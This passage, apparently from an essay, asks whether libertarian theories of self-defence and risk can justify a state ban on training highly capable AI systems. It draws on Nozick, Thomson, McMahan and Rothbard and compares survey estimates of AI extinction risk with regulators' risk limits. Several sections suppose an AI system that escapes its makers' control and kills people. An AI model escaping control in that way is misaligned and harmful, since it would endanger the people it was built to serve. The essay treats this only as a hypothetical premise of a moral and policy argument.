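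A liable person still has some protection, such as the necessity condition, which restricts a defender to the least harmful means that will work. Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, imagines that a man who has long hated you is chasing you across a meadow in a truck, and that you have an anti-tank gun. You may blow up the truck, but not if you could stop him by shouting a threat. Necessity also depends on how reliable each means is. If breaking an attacker's arm has a 10% chance of saving the victim and killing him has a 90% chance, killing him seems necessary, but this becomes doubtful if breaking his arm would work 70% of the time. So a state that could make a training run safe by posting inspectors in the building may not forbid the run, unless the inspectors would be much more likely to fail than a ban.

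However, defenders do not have to choose the least harmful option overall. Suppose a victim can escape by pushing his attacker off a ledge, breaking the attacker's leg, or by jumping off himself, breaking his own arm. Most people think he may push, and a common explanation is that harm to a liable person counts for less. A company building a dangerous AI system therefore could not insist that everyone else pay for protection against it just because that would be cheaper than stopping work.

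Philosophers disagree about why unnecessary defensive force is wrong. Internalists, including Jeff McMahan, hold that a person is liable only to the least harmful means of stopping him, so a defender who does more harm than that violates his rights. On the standard externalist view, the extra force is wrong but does not wrong the attacker, who lost his protection against it by attacking. If the internalists are right, a needlessly harsh regulation violates the company's rights, and the four-step argument cannot excuse it.

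The other limit is that the defense must be proportionate to the threat. If a woman is about to slap you for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, you may not use a flamethrower to stop her, even if nothing else would work. A ban on a training run is easily proportionate when lives are at stake. Thomson thinks you may kill an attacker to save your life, your eyes or your legs, and stopping someone from training a model is far milder than killing him.

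The prison terms in Sanders and Casar's bill are harder to defend in this way. McMahan distinguishes liability from desert. If someone deserves harm, there is a reason to harm him even when this protects nobody, but there is no such reason if he is merely liable. Arresting a developer to stop a training run defends people, but keeping him in prison for twenty years after the danger has passed is punishment. A libertarian may have reasons to punish rights violators, or to threaten punishment as a deterrent, but the four-step argument does not provide them.

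### Threats without fault

A developer might concede all this and reply that only wrongdoers are liable, while its own staff have been careful and mean no harm. Nozick's view of defence largely undermines this reply. In his example, someone throws a man down a deep well while you are at the bottom. The man will survive if he lands on you, but you will die. You have a ray gun that could disintegrate him first. The falling man is an *innocent threat*, a person who endangers others without choosing to or being at fault. Nozick holds that a principle against aggression does not forbid force in defence against such a person, "even though he is innocent and deserves no retribution". He thinks that special principles must govern these cases but does not work them out. He asks, for instance, whether you become an innocent threat to the falling man by aiming at him, so that he may shoot back.

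Thomson supplies the argument that Nozick left out. You have a right that the truck driver not kill you. He will kill you, and so violate that right, unless you kill him. He therefore has no right that you not kill him. In her second case, a villain has drugged the driver, making him temporarily mad. The driver now has a perfect excuse but still no permission to kill you, so he will violate your right if he does. In her last case, a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff towards the deck where you are lying, and you can save yourself by moving your awning so that the man falls onto the road instead. Thomson thinks you may move it, because a person can violate a right without being at fault and even without acting.

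Many philosophers reject that conclusion. On Thomson's account, your right is a moral constraint on others. McMahan (2005) points out in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* that nothing can morally constrain a falling boulder or a charging tiger, so neither can violate a right. He thinks the same is true of the falling man, who is not exercising agency. Thomson's defenders can answer that the man, unlike the boulder, is a moral agent, even if he is not acting as one. But her account also has trouble with people who are in the way. If someone maliciously blocks your escape from a fire, you may presumably use force against him. If fault and agency are irrelevant, it seems you may do the same to someone who blocks the exit innocently, but Thomson denies this.

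Michael Otsuka argues that the falling man is no more responsible for your danger than an innocent bystander is. Since you may not kill a bystander to save yourself, he concludes that you may not kill the falling man either. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (4)* (2003), a blog post on Otsuka's book, quotes his statement of the obvious objection. Someone who accepts the equivalence but is sure that you may kill the falling man could conclude that you may kill the bystander too. The equivalence alone doesn't settle which belief to give up, but the belief about bystanders looks firmer. Without it, a starving prisoner in another of Thomson's examples would be allowed to eat a baby that his captors had put in his dungeon.

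McMahan's own view is that a person is liable if he is morally responsible, through an act without objective justification, for a threat of unjust harm, even if he is not to blame. In one of his examples, a driver who maintains her car well and always drives cautiously loses control in a freak accident and is about to hit a pedestrian. She is not at fault, but she chose to drive for her own purposes, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to others. Since one of the two must die, McMahan thinks it fairer that she should. By contrast, a man who is about to make a phone call, unaware that a villain has rigged his phone to set off a bomb, is not liable. He acts freely and will cause a death, but he could not have foreseen it.

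Developers of the most capable systems resemble the driver more than the man with the phone, since they know that many experts fear such systems. In *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, Bazargan (2016) calls people who bear some responsibility for a wrongful threat without being culpable "minimally responsible threateners". They include people who reasonably but mistakenly believe that a morally risky activity will do no wrongful harm. The table applies three views of liability to possible developers.

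| The developer | Liable only if blameworthy | Liable if responsible (McMahan) | Liable without fault or agency (Thomson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a system that it knows will kill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takes great care with a known risk, but the system will kill anyway | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has no reason to suspect any danger | No | No | Yes |

The middle row is the contested one. Critics of McMahan think he puts too much weight on a small difference between drivers and pedestrians, since pedestrians also know that cars sometimes crash and could have stayed at home. That objection is much weaker for AI, because nobody can avoid a system that might kill everyone by staying at home. Jonathan Quong defends the careful driver differently, arguing that careful driving benefits people enough to be a justified practice, and so we have no right against others driving carefully. A developer could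 argue the same about careful AI research. But a libertarian who refuses to weigh one person's death against other people's gains cannot easily use this defence, unless the practice's benefits to each person it endangers outweigh the risk to that person.

The dispute is mostly about *killing* people who are not at fault, whereas the officials only want to stop such people from working. McMahan treats liability as a matter of degree, so someone with little responsibility may be liable to a mild restriction but not to serious harm. Stopping a developer that is not liable at all is still a small infringement, which the officials must justify as Thomson justified breaking open the box.

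### Acting for the victims

The officials would be protecting other people, most of whom they will never meet. Thomson thinks a third party may generally do for the victim what the victim may do for herself. You may blow up the truck because of the "entirely impersonal fact" that the driver will otherwise violate your right, and a passer-by with an anti-tank gun can act on that fact as well as you can. Some philosophers hold that victims have a special permission, which strangers lack, because their own lives are at risk. Thomson replies that if the risk to their lives were what mattered, the permission would also cover people who are not attackers, such as the baby in the dungeon. Extending the permission to people we love does not help, since a man could then lose his chance of rescue because nobody loved him.

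If a passer-by may stop the builder, the state can do so too without violating the libertarian requirement that it claim no power individuals lack. But those who think people may give extra weight to their own lives can allow you to shoot the falling man and still forbid a stranger to do it for you. On that view, officials have a good case for stopping liable builders and a weaker one for stopping builders who are wholly innocent.

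Thomson adds that the passer-by may also choose to do nothing. Nozick holds that people usually acquire a right to protection only by contract. The four-step argument therefore shows at most that a state *may* impose the ban. Whether the state is obliged to impose it depends on what it has undertaken to do for its citizens.

Some citizens may not want this protection, because they think the benefits of advanced AI are worth the danger. Several philosophers hold that nobody may defend a victim who validly refuses help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-defence describes an alcoholic who is beating his five adult children. Four refuse help and one wants it. Most people think a neighbour may still step in. One explanation is that the neighbour should count only the benefit to the fifth child when judging whether the force is proportionate. By the same reasoning, if forbidding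 a training run is proportionate to saving one life, protecting one person who has not refused is enough to justify it. Officials would need to protect more people only to justify harming those who are not liable, such as bystanders.

### Whose killing it would be

All of this assumes the second premise, that building the system would violate people's rights. Suppose a company trains a system and loses control of it, and the system kills people. The directors did not intend the deaths, and none of them killed anyone directly. For the premise to be true, someone must still have violated the victims' rights.

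Perhaps the system itself violated the victims' rights. It would have to be a moral agent, able to recognize a duty and act on it, since McMahan's point about boulders and tigers applies to machines as well. If it were one, the company would only have made a killer, and a libertarian might say that officials should stop the system and leave the company alone. Some philosophers hold that only the person who directly poses a threat is liable. The usual counterexample is an archer who shoots poisoned arrows at a victim, where one accomplice made the arrows and another poisoned them. It is hard to believe that the victim may shoot the archer but neither accomplice.

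Not everyone whose earlier actions led to a killing is liable, however. McMahan compares a murderer's mother, who knew when she had a child that there was a tiny chance he would grow up to kill, with an official whose dishonest legal arguments allow an interrogator to torture an innocent suspect. Only the official is liable, because his arguments help to cause the torturer's act itself. Developers create a system, as the mother does her son, but they also train it to behave in particular ways and choose where to release it. This makes them more like the official, and the resemblance is stronger the more their training explains the killing. The need to stop them also supports their liability, since they might be the last people officials could stop if no one could regain control of the system once it was running.

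It is simpler to treat the system as a thing, like a truck or a bullet. Thomson notes that a museum curator can ask which of several bullets killed Kennedy and get a true answer, although bullets commit no aggression. The answer does not excuse the person who fired the bullet. A system that escapes its makers is more like the careful driver's car than a bullet, because nobody aims it, but its makers still chose to set it going. They meet Otsuka's conditions for moral responsibility because they are of sound mind, in control of their actions and aware that what they are doing is dangerous. This is the most favourable reading for the four-step argument, because the people who commit the violation are the ones the ban restrains.

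A case from the literature on self-defence suggests that stopping a developer may be justified even if rivals would build the system anyway and its own work makes no difference to who dies. A man is drowning someone in a bathtub and pays 110 helpers to pour in a litre of water each, although 100 litres would be enough. No single helper makes a difference, but it seems the victim may use force against any of them if that is the only way to escape.

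A more promising reply is that the benefits of the system justify the deaths. McMahan holds that a person whose act is justified is not liable to defensive harm. In his example, a bomber pilot in a just war attacks a military target, and the blast will also kill civilians across the border in a neutral country. If the attack is justified, the pilot infringes the civilians' rights but does not violate them. McMahan thinks the civilians may then shoot at him in self-defence, but that outsiders must stay neutral, and a state protecting its citizens from a developer is an outsider. So the second premise has to claim that building the system would *violate* rights, not merely infringe them. That claim is easy to defend if the system would kill everyone, since nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits. It is much harder to defend if the system would kill a few people and cure the diseases of millions.

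Finally, the deaths might be an accident for which nobody is responsible. Suppose a laboratory trains a small program to sort medical scans, all the experts think it harmless, and it unforeseeably causes thousands of deaths. On McMahan's account, the makers are in the same position as the man with the rigged phone. Unless one agrees with Thomson that a person can violate a right without fault or even agency, these deaths involve no rights violations.

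This creates a serious problem for a utilitarian of rights, who counts violations and not deaths. Let p be the share of the expected deaths that would be violations. Using the symbols from the comparison of liberty and lives, a ban now lowers the weighted total only when

k × p × D > r × N.

If only a tenth of the expected deaths would be violations, a killing in the one-in-a-million case has to be more than 125 times as grave as a restriction, instead of 12.5 times. If none would be, the ban adds violations and prevents none, however many people it saves, so a minimizer of violations must oppose it. With the most capable systems, that share is unlikely to be zero, since public warnings make it hard for anyone to plead ignorance. But someone who thinks only the blameworthy violate rights would have to leave every death caused by a careful company out of the count.

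The four-step argument might survive even then. Most theories of defence hold that people are liable to defensive force only if they threaten to wrong somebody. *In defense of no one* (Bowen and Goodrich 2025) rejects this with the case of Alma, who can deplete or conserve a stock of resources. If she depletes it, life will be slightly better for a century and much worse several centuries later, though still worth living. Her choice affects who will be born, so the people of that later time would never have existed if she had conserved. None of them is worse off than they would otherwise have been, so it seems she wrongs nobody. Yet depleting the stock is impermissible, and Bowen and Goodrich think we would not wrong her by using some force to stop her.

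They test this by supposing that you can prevent the depletion only with a bomb that will injure either Alma or Bea, who is uninvolved. If injuring Alma were merely the lesser evil, you would have no reason to choose her over Bea. But surely you should injure Alma, which suggests that she is liable. They conclude that liability requires an impermissible act, whether or not it wrongs anyone. They judge permissibility by the facts, not the agent's evidence, so building a system that will in fact kill everyone could meet this condition even if nobody was at fault. But the condition is only necessary, so meeting it does not show that a faultless builder is liable.

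A libertarian would in any case find this defense hard to accept. Nozick still wrote in 2001, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, that a society should coercively demand only an "ethics of respect", which consists of negative rights. If officials may also use force against conduct that wrongs nobody, they could force Alma to conserve resources for people who would have no complaint against her. Libertarians created their theory partly to rule out such laws.

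### People who never exist

Human extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who would have lived later, perhaps many more people than are alive today. This may be a terrible loss, but it does not clearly violate anyone's rights, because people who never exist are not there to be wronged. Bowen and Goodrich find it difficult to see how nonexistence could be worse for someone than existing. They note that some philosophers think a person can be harmed by coming into existence in a bad state, even if their life is good on the whole. That idea applies only to people who come to exist, like the later generations in Alma's case.

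The case is different for people who will be born before the system kills them. Suppose a company builds a system in 2027 that kills everyone in 2060. Many of the victims will be children who did not exist in 2027, but when they die they will have the same claim not to be killed as anyone else. Nozick holds that an existing person has claims even against someone who created him in order to violate them, so acting before the children were born can hardly excuse the company.

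Humanity could go extinct without anyone's rights being violated. If everyone alive freely decided not to have children, there would be no people left in a little over a century. A libertarian state could only try to change people's minds, since forcing them to have children would violate their rights. An AI system that killed everyone would prevent the same later generations from existing, but it would also kill about eight billion people. A system that sterilized everyone against their will would kill nobody, but it would still assault each living person. So when libertarians object to extinction on the basis of rights, they are objecting to what it would do to the living.

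A utilitarian of rights who cared only about minimizing violations would even have to call the childless extinction the best available future, since a world without people contains no violations and any world with people will almost certainly contain some. Nozick noticed that hardly anyone values rights this way. He pointed out that we would rather live in a good society where people sometimes violate our rights than be safe and alone on a desert island.

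## When imposing a risk of death violates a right

On almost any theory of defence, a state may stop a company whose system will certainly kill people, but nobody knows of a developer in that position. Officials can say at most that a real training run might lead to deaths, perhaps everyone's, and the directors can reply that a company which might never hurt anyone has not violated anyone's rights. The libertarian argument for a ban therefore has to rest on a claim about risk. Supporters of a ban could say that exposing people to a large enough risk of death violates their rights even if they survive. Or they could say that only the killing would violate a right, but that officials may use force to prevent a sufficiently likely killing. Either way, they must say how much risk is too much, and libertarians have never agreed on an answer.

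### Nozick's missing line

Almost everything people do puts strangers at some risk. A plane may crash on a house, and a careful driver may lose control of her car. If every risk of death violated a right, a libertarian would have to forbid flying and driving. But if imposing a risk never violated a right, a man could hold a revolver with one bullet in it to a stranger's head and pull the trigger without violating anyone's rights, as long as the gun didn't fire.

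In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick considers a rule that seems to sort these cases. The worse the harm, the smaller the probability of it that a person has to put up with. Let p be the probability that an act harms someone, H the size of the harm to her, and V a fixed value that is the same for all acts. The act violates her right if

p × H ≥ V.

Suppose V is 100 on a scale where a broken leg counts as 1,000 and death as 1,000,000. Then an act violates a person's right if it carries a 10% risk of breaking her leg or a 1-in-10,000 risk of killing her. The rule applies to each person separately, so it does not add her risk to anyone else's.

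V is hard to choose. The obvious candidate is the smallest harm that violates a right when it is certain, but the natural-rights tradition, to which Nozick belongs, holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If V is larger than the harm of losing a penny, the rule implies that stealing a penny violates nobody's rights. If V equals that harm, and death is as bad as losing $10 million, then imposing a one-in-a-billion risk of death violates a right, and hardly anyone could drive to work without violating someone's rights. Even a penny is not the minimum, because the tradition condemns the theft of anything at all, so it gives no smallest certain harm to use as V.

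Nozick doubts that the tradition can draw the line in a principled way. He allows in a footnote that any cut-off will look arbitrary to someone who considers only probabilities, and that a theory might use other considerations to fix it, but he knows of no satisfactory theory that does. People do consider an activity's value. They permit mining and railways but forbid compulsory Russian roulette, even with enough empty chambers that the risk is no greater than the one mining and railways impose on passers-by. In Nozick's state of nature, however, nobody has the authority to decide which activities are valuable enough, and a libertarian should hesitate to let one person's gain determine what another must endure.

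Since he has no line, Nozick sets out three things a society could do about a risky act:

1. Forbid it and punish whoever does it, even if the person pays compensation or harms nobody.
2. Permit it, provided the person compensates anyone who is actually harmed.
3. Permit it, provided the person compensates everyone put at risk, harmed or not.

Paying only those who are harmed is by far the cheapest option to administer, but nobody can compensate the dead. Nozick suggests that people could sell the right to the posthumous payment while they are alive, to a company that buys many such rights, and spend the money. This would not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect, so no company would buy the right today. When an act endangers everyone, promising to compensate the victims therefore amounts to permitting the act for free. The remaining options are to forbid the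 act or to pay everyone beforehand.

Nozick also discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's proposal that people would agree to let each other impose the normal risks of life, each accepting some danger in return for the freedom to create it. Nozick thinks this is unfair to children who die before they can use that freedom. The proposal suits AI even less, because most people whom drivers endanger can drive too, but a farmer endangered by a training run imposes no comparable risk on the company. The company could answer that the farmer will benefit from its inventions, but that would be compensation for the risk, not an exchange of equal freedoms.

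Those who forbid a risky activity may owe compensation too. Nozick argues that they owe it to people whom the prohibition disadvantages, such as someone with epilepsy who is barred from driving, but not to a manufacturer whose neighbours stop a dangerous process.

### The danger to each person

Most industrial accidents would kill only a few of the people exposed to the risk. If a chemical plant has a 1% chance of an explosion that would kill ten of its 10,000 neighbours, and nobody can tell which ten, each neighbour's risk of death is one in 100,000. By contrast, a 1% chance that everyone dies gives each living person a 1% risk of death. Any one person can object to that on her own behalf, without appealing to the risk to the other eight billion people.

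Regulators' limits help in judging whether 1% is a lot to impose on someone. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets the limit at a 1-in-10,000 risk of death per year for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers in dangerous jobs. Above these limits, HSE rules an activity out whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Between these limits and one in a million per year, people may tolerate a risk for the sake of the benefits, as long as those responsible keep it as low as is reasonably practicable. HSE regards a risk of one in a million as very low and normally asks for little more to be done below that level. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still works within this framework. Its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains that a company must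 pay for a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and for high risks ONR starts from a factor of ten.

This has the structure Nozick was looking for, with a limit on what anyone may impose on one person and a comparison of costs and benefits below that limit. But HSE says that such limits result from deliberation and negotiation and reflect what the people involved value. It did not derive this one from a theory of rights. A libertarian can treat the figure as evidence of how much danger people think it fair to impose on a stranger, but not as the content of a natural right.

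Estimates of the danger from AI vary widely. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's organisers, adds that three of four similar questions produced a median of 5% and the other 10%. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported a senior employee's estimate for the next decade at one of the leading developers. Fifty-nine people who work on preventing extinction, surveyed in February 2026, gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A few years ago, superforecasters,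 who have an excellent record of predicting events, put the probability of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38%.

HSE's limits are yearly, so the estimates need converting to yearly risks. If the risk is the same every year and the total over T years is P, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). The question the researchers answered had no end date, and the table spreads their answer over a century.

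| Estimate | Years | Yearly risk to each person | Compared with HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 77 | 1 in 20,000 | Half |
| AI researchers' median, 5% | 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 times |
| People working on extinction risk, median 25% | 74 | 1 in 260 | Almost 40 times |
| Anthropic researcher, more than 10% | 10 | 1 in 95 | More than 100 times |

Only the superforecasters' figure falls below the limit, and it is still fifty times the level HSE treats as very low. On that estimate, a regulator who treated AI like a chemical plant would permit the work but require every precaution that was not grossly expensive. On the other estimates, the regulator would stop the work.

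The comparison is rougher than the table makes it look. Two of the four estimates include disempowerment, which need not kill anyone. On libertarian principles, it need not violate rights either, if AI systems outcompete people for jobs and property without force or fraud. All four estimates cover the danger from every developer together, so one company's share is smaller. The superforecasters also answered before the recent advances in AI.

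More importantly, nobody has measured any of these probabilities. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that a figure like 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. The complaint is fair, since superforecasters and experts in the field differ roughly tenfold, as *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes. That paper also reports putting the researchers' survey question to 241 language models. Their answers clustered narrowly around 10%, but this agreement is weak evidence because the models learned from much the same texts. ONR does not use numerical estimates in nuclear security because an intelligent adversary plans deliberately, and the risk from an AI system that resisted its makers might be as hard to quantify. But a lack of data is no reason to put the chance of extinction below one in 10,000 a year,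 when most people who study the question think it is higher.

HSE also has a limit that adds people together. It considers an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an event that killed eight billion people would be tolerable no more than about once in 800 billion years. HSE wrote this limit for industrial plants and warns against applying it to very different hazards. A follower of Nozick could not rely on it anyway, because it makes the wrong done to one neighbour depend on how many other neighbours there are.

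### Paying everyone beforehand

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that libertarians can object to what AI companies are doing without making an exception to their principles. He starts with a neighbour whose factory fills your air with lead dust, a case where many libertarians would make the owner pay for the damage. But some people risk causing more damage than they could pay for. If a hundred people each have a 1% chance of doing damage ten times greater than their wealth, they can pool their money to cover the damage if one of them causes it. Someone who takes the risk without such insurance keeps the gains if things go well but leaves other people with the losses if they go badly. Soares considers this an indirect form of theft and thinks AI developers are committing it against everyone alive.

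Ordinary insurance would not help, because an insurer would sell a cheap policy that pays out only when everyone is dead. So Soares says that "apocalypse insurance" must pay in advance. The company would pay each person now for permission to risk their life. This is the last of Nozick's three possibilities, arranged as a trade. If the risk is small and the profits are large, the company could offer enough that people would rather take the money than avoid the risk. Airlines, for example, would owe tiny sums to the people they fly over. A company that could not afford the price would have to stop.

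One reader estimated that the insurance would cost about $100 billion a year, using the superforecasters' 0.38% and valuing the world at twenty years of its economic output. That is $12.50 a year for each living person in return for a 1-in-20,000 risk of death, which prices a life at $250,000. The reader admitted that the figure was far too low because it left out the value of human lives. At $10 million a life, close to what American regulators use, each person would be owed $500 a year, or $4 trillion in total. With the AI researchers' median of 5% over a century, the total would be about $40 trillion a year, roughly a third of world output. No company could pay that, so for most of the published estimates the insurance would work as a prohibition.

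Other readers objected to the idea itself. One pointed out that there is no probability on which to base the premium, because people's degrees of belief differ and there are no past extinctions from which to calculate a frequency. Superforecasters' and experts' estimates differ tenfold, so the premium would also differ tenfold depending on whose estimate was used.

Price is a problem even when everyone agrees about the risk. The same reader would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any sum if he already had $50 million. Since the company needs everyone's permission, a single rich person could make it uninsurable. Another reader worried that the price would instead be too easy to pay. A company that hoped to control a tenth of the universe could promise humanity an extra hundredth of it, in theory a fair exchange, and keep taking the same risks.

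A libertarian's most natural objection is that lawmakers would be charging people for harm they had not done, based on estimates that someone in the government would have to choose. Anyone who wanted to suppress an activity could claim that it harms others and charge people for doing it. One reader gave the example of a law against homosexuality on the ground that God will punish the city with a hurricane. Another replied that courts can tell a real cause from an imaginary one, as they already do when they decide whether a factory's dust made a child ill. That reply works for lead but less well for extinction, where honest experts disagree.

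Soares did not offer his scheme as a policy. He doubts that the world could run it, and he supports a shutdown enforced by states as a last resort. His narrower claim, that taking an uncompensated risk with someone's life can wrong her, does not depend on a precise price. But if imposing a risk requires consent, and each person may refuse any price, then one person could stop all flights. To avoid this, a libertarian needs either a level of risk that people must accept without compensation or a price that binds even those who refuse it. Nozick takes the second option, since he requires only that compensation leave a person no worse off.

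Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, thinks this gives up the idea of rights as limits. He quotes the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who holds that a purchase is permissible because the seller agreed to it, whereas compensation only makes amends for a wrong. There is also no market in which to discover the fair price of a risk that the victim refuses to sell.

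### Rothbard's demand for an overt act

Some libertarians would reject the argument at a much earlier step. Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted private companies to replace the state, denied that risk alone could justify force. In *The Right to Self-Defense*, a Mises Daily excerpt from his book *The Ethics of Liberty*, he writes that a threat has to be "palpable, immediate, and direct". The aggressor must also have begun some overt act. On his view, a person may not shoot a man across the street because the man's angry look worries them, and in doubtful cases the burden of proof lies with whoever uses force.

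Rothbard feared what a looser rule would permit. Supporters of Prohibition in the 1920s argued that drinkers were more likely to commit crimes, so banning alcohol protected people and their property. By the same logic, a state could force everybody to take vitamins on the grounds that people who lack them are irritable and irritable people commit crimes. In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, published in Mises Daily, he turns this argument against Nozick's treatment of risk. If officials may act on fear of what people might do, he argues, they could lock up every teenager who belongs to a group with a high crime rate and compensate them with good food and playgrounds. He also denies that such risks can be calculated, because he thinks only events that are alike and happen many times, such as lotteries and spins of a roulette wheel, have measurable probabilities.

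The warning about tyranny deserves to be taken seriously. Sanders and Casar's ban would cover even a harmless AI system if it were capable enough, and a state that may forbid whatever somebody fears would have no reason to stop at AI. But Rothbard's examples are poor comparisons. Prohibition punished millions of people whose drinking harmed nobody in order to prevent crimes by a few other drinkers. Halting the training of the most capable systems would restrict a handful of companies, and the feared harm would come from those companies' own work.

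Rothbard's claim about measurement weakens the developers' case as much as the officials', because if nobody can measure the risk, nobody can show that it is small. He therefore needs the burden of proof to settle the matter in the developers' favour. Placing that burden on the defender makes sense when a mistake can be put right, since a victim who waited too long, or her heirs, can still take the aggressor to court. After an extinction there would be no courts or heirs. Requiring an immediate threat makes sense for a similar reason. You lose little by waiting until a robber draws his gun if you can still defend yourself then, but you may lose everything by waiting for an overt act if an AI system escapes control before anyone notices one.

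Rothbard also borrows from another libertarian, Williamson Evers, the idea that each individual properly assumes risk over his own person and property. He infers that nobody may force others to reduce the risks he faces. A critic could draw the opposite conclusion from the same idea, because a company that risks other people's lives, and not just its own money, is assuming risk over persons who do not belong to it.

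### Acts of aggression and acts that raise the odds

Warren defends a more careful version of Rothbard's position. He accepts that people are never completely certain. A householder may defend himself against an intruder without being sure that the gun is real, or loaded, or that the safety catch is off. Nozick could say that the householder is therefore weighing probabilities like everyone else. Warren answers that beginning to cross someone's boundary differs in kind from merely making a crossing more likely. An armed robber forcing his way into a house has begun to cross a boundary. Known robbers who meet for a pizza may be making a crossing more likely, but nobody may use force against them for that. Warren uses the ordinary notion of an aggressive act to tell the two apart, and he refuses to define it by any level of probability.

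A separate complaint is that Nozick lets a protection agency forbid methods of enforcing rights when it has too little information about whether they are reliable. Warren thinks this makes Rothbard's fear hard to dismiss, because it would allow force against unknown risks as well as known ones. A law that banned AI training until the developer had proved its system safe would be open to the same complaint.

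It is hard to apply Warren's line to a large training run. A company uses a building full of computers to adjust a model on an enormous quantity of text and other data until it performs well. The staff do not attack or target anyone, and most of them hope to benefit the people they endanger. By the ordinary notion of aggression, this is no more an aggressive act than the robbers' pizza, so the state would have to leave it alone, however high the risk.

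But the robbers have to decide to rob someone before anybody is in danger. A training run could produce a system that causes harm without any further decision to cause it. Whether the company's later choices break the connection between the run and the harm is a separate question, close to the one Nozick raises about pre-emptive attack. The run looks more like an experiment with a deadly virus in a badly sealed laboratory. Warren concedes in a footnote that his account does not obviously justify prohibiting dangerous science experiments or drunk driving. Few people, libertarians included, would accept a theory of rights that leaves the laboratory's neighbours no remedy until the virus escapes. This is a serious problem for his account, and training runs are among the cases that raise it.

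Russian roulette suggests that the line is in the wrong place. Suppose a man fires at a stranger with a revolver that has a hundred chambers and one bullet. Pulling the trigger is surely an aggressive act, even though it will almost certainly harm nobody, and Nozick says that someone who stops such a player in self-defence owes him nothing. Now suppose a company's training run has the same 1% chance of killing her. The man aims at her and the company does not, which may make him a worse person. But McMahan thinks that careful drivers who lose control of their cars are liable, even though they do not aim at pedestrians.

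Warren could widen the notion of aggression to include starting a process that one cannot control and that may kill people. He seems partly willing to do this, since he thinks it acceptable to kill a mad scientist to save the world. Lighting a bonfire beside a neighbour's thatched roof is plausibly aggression in this sense, whatever the person who lights it intends. But lighting a candle indoors might also burn the neighbour's house down, and the only difference seems to be how likely that is. So Warren would again need a threshold of probability. Other rights theorists, including Thomson (1990) and David McCarthy (1997), defend a right not to be exposed to risks of harm. Warren thinks this departs further from absolute rights than Nozick's view does.

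### Absolute rules without certainty

Libertarians share this difficulty with anyone who believes in an absolute rule. In 2006 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith asked what a rule never to kill an innocent person requires when you do not know whether someone is innocent. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save them only by shooting him. The rule permits shooting him if he is doing it deliberately but not if he is unaware of the danger, and you cannot tell which is true.

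If the rule forbids shooting whenever there is any chance that he is innocent, you may never shoot anyone, because that chance is never zero. If it forbids shooting only when you are certain that he is innocent, it will hardly ever forbid anything. The rule therefore needs a cut-off somewhere between the two. Suppose it forbids shooting when the chance of killing an innocent person is above 5%, and this skier has a 4% chance of being innocent. You may shoot. Now add another skier, on a different slope, who threatens ten other people and also has a 4% chance of being innocent. Considered alone, he may be shot too. But if you shoot both, the chance that you kill at least one innocent person is

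1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.84%,

which is above the cut-off. The rule permits you to shoot each of them and forbids you to shoot both.

Michael Huemer argued in 2010 that the problem affects every theory that gives one kind of reason absolute priority over others. Under uncertainty, such a theory will either have no bearing on real decisions, make absurd demands, or permit each of two acts while forbidding doing both.

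Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch had already offered deontologists a reply in 2008. Deontological constraints protect individuals, so a deontologist should consider each skier separately. Neither skier has a 7.84% chance of being wrongly killed, since that figure comes from combining the risks to both. If shooting each is permissible, then so is shooting both. This is a good answer, and it comes from the same concern with separate persons that leads Nozick to reject sacrificing one person for others.

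The reply does not work as well for AI, because the risks fall on the same people. Suppose the cut-off for a risk of death is 1%, and ten developers each carry out one training run with an independent 0.5% chance of killing everyone. Each run is within the limit. But the farmer's chance of dying is now

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%,

almost five times what the limit allows, and that number does describe someone's situation. Considering her separately makes her complaint stronger. The same thing happens if one company does all ten runs, and there the remedy is fairly clear, since a company that divides a large risk into small pieces is still responsible for the whole of it. With ten independent companies, none of them has exposed her to more than the cut-off.

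Nozick noticed this problem with ordinary risks. Acts that are harmless enough on their own can add up to a serious danger, but forbidding all of them would be needlessly strict when some could safely go ahead. Someone has to choose which to allow, or tax them all until few enough remain, and in a state of nature nobody has the standing to do either. A state could allow two of the ten runs, whose combined risk is just under 1%, and refuse the other eight. Each of the eight refused companies could then truthfully say that its own run would have been within the limit.

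## Harm that depends on later decisions

Even if the officials and the directors agreed on a cut-off for risk, Nozick would not let the state forbid everything above it. He thinks a state may forbid one act but not another that makes the same harm equally likely, depending on whether the harm can follow without a further wrong decision by the person who acted. A company takes many steps between buying its first computer chips and releasing a finished AI system, so this test determines how early officials may step in.

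Nozick needs the test for his own argument. He holds that a protection agency may stop others from punishing its clients by unreliable methods, because those methods are too risky. But a growing rival agency is also a risk, so a critic could say that the strongest agency may forbid people to join a rival too. Nozick wants to allow only the first prohibition, and he uses the example of war to distinguish them.

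### Two dangerous neighbours

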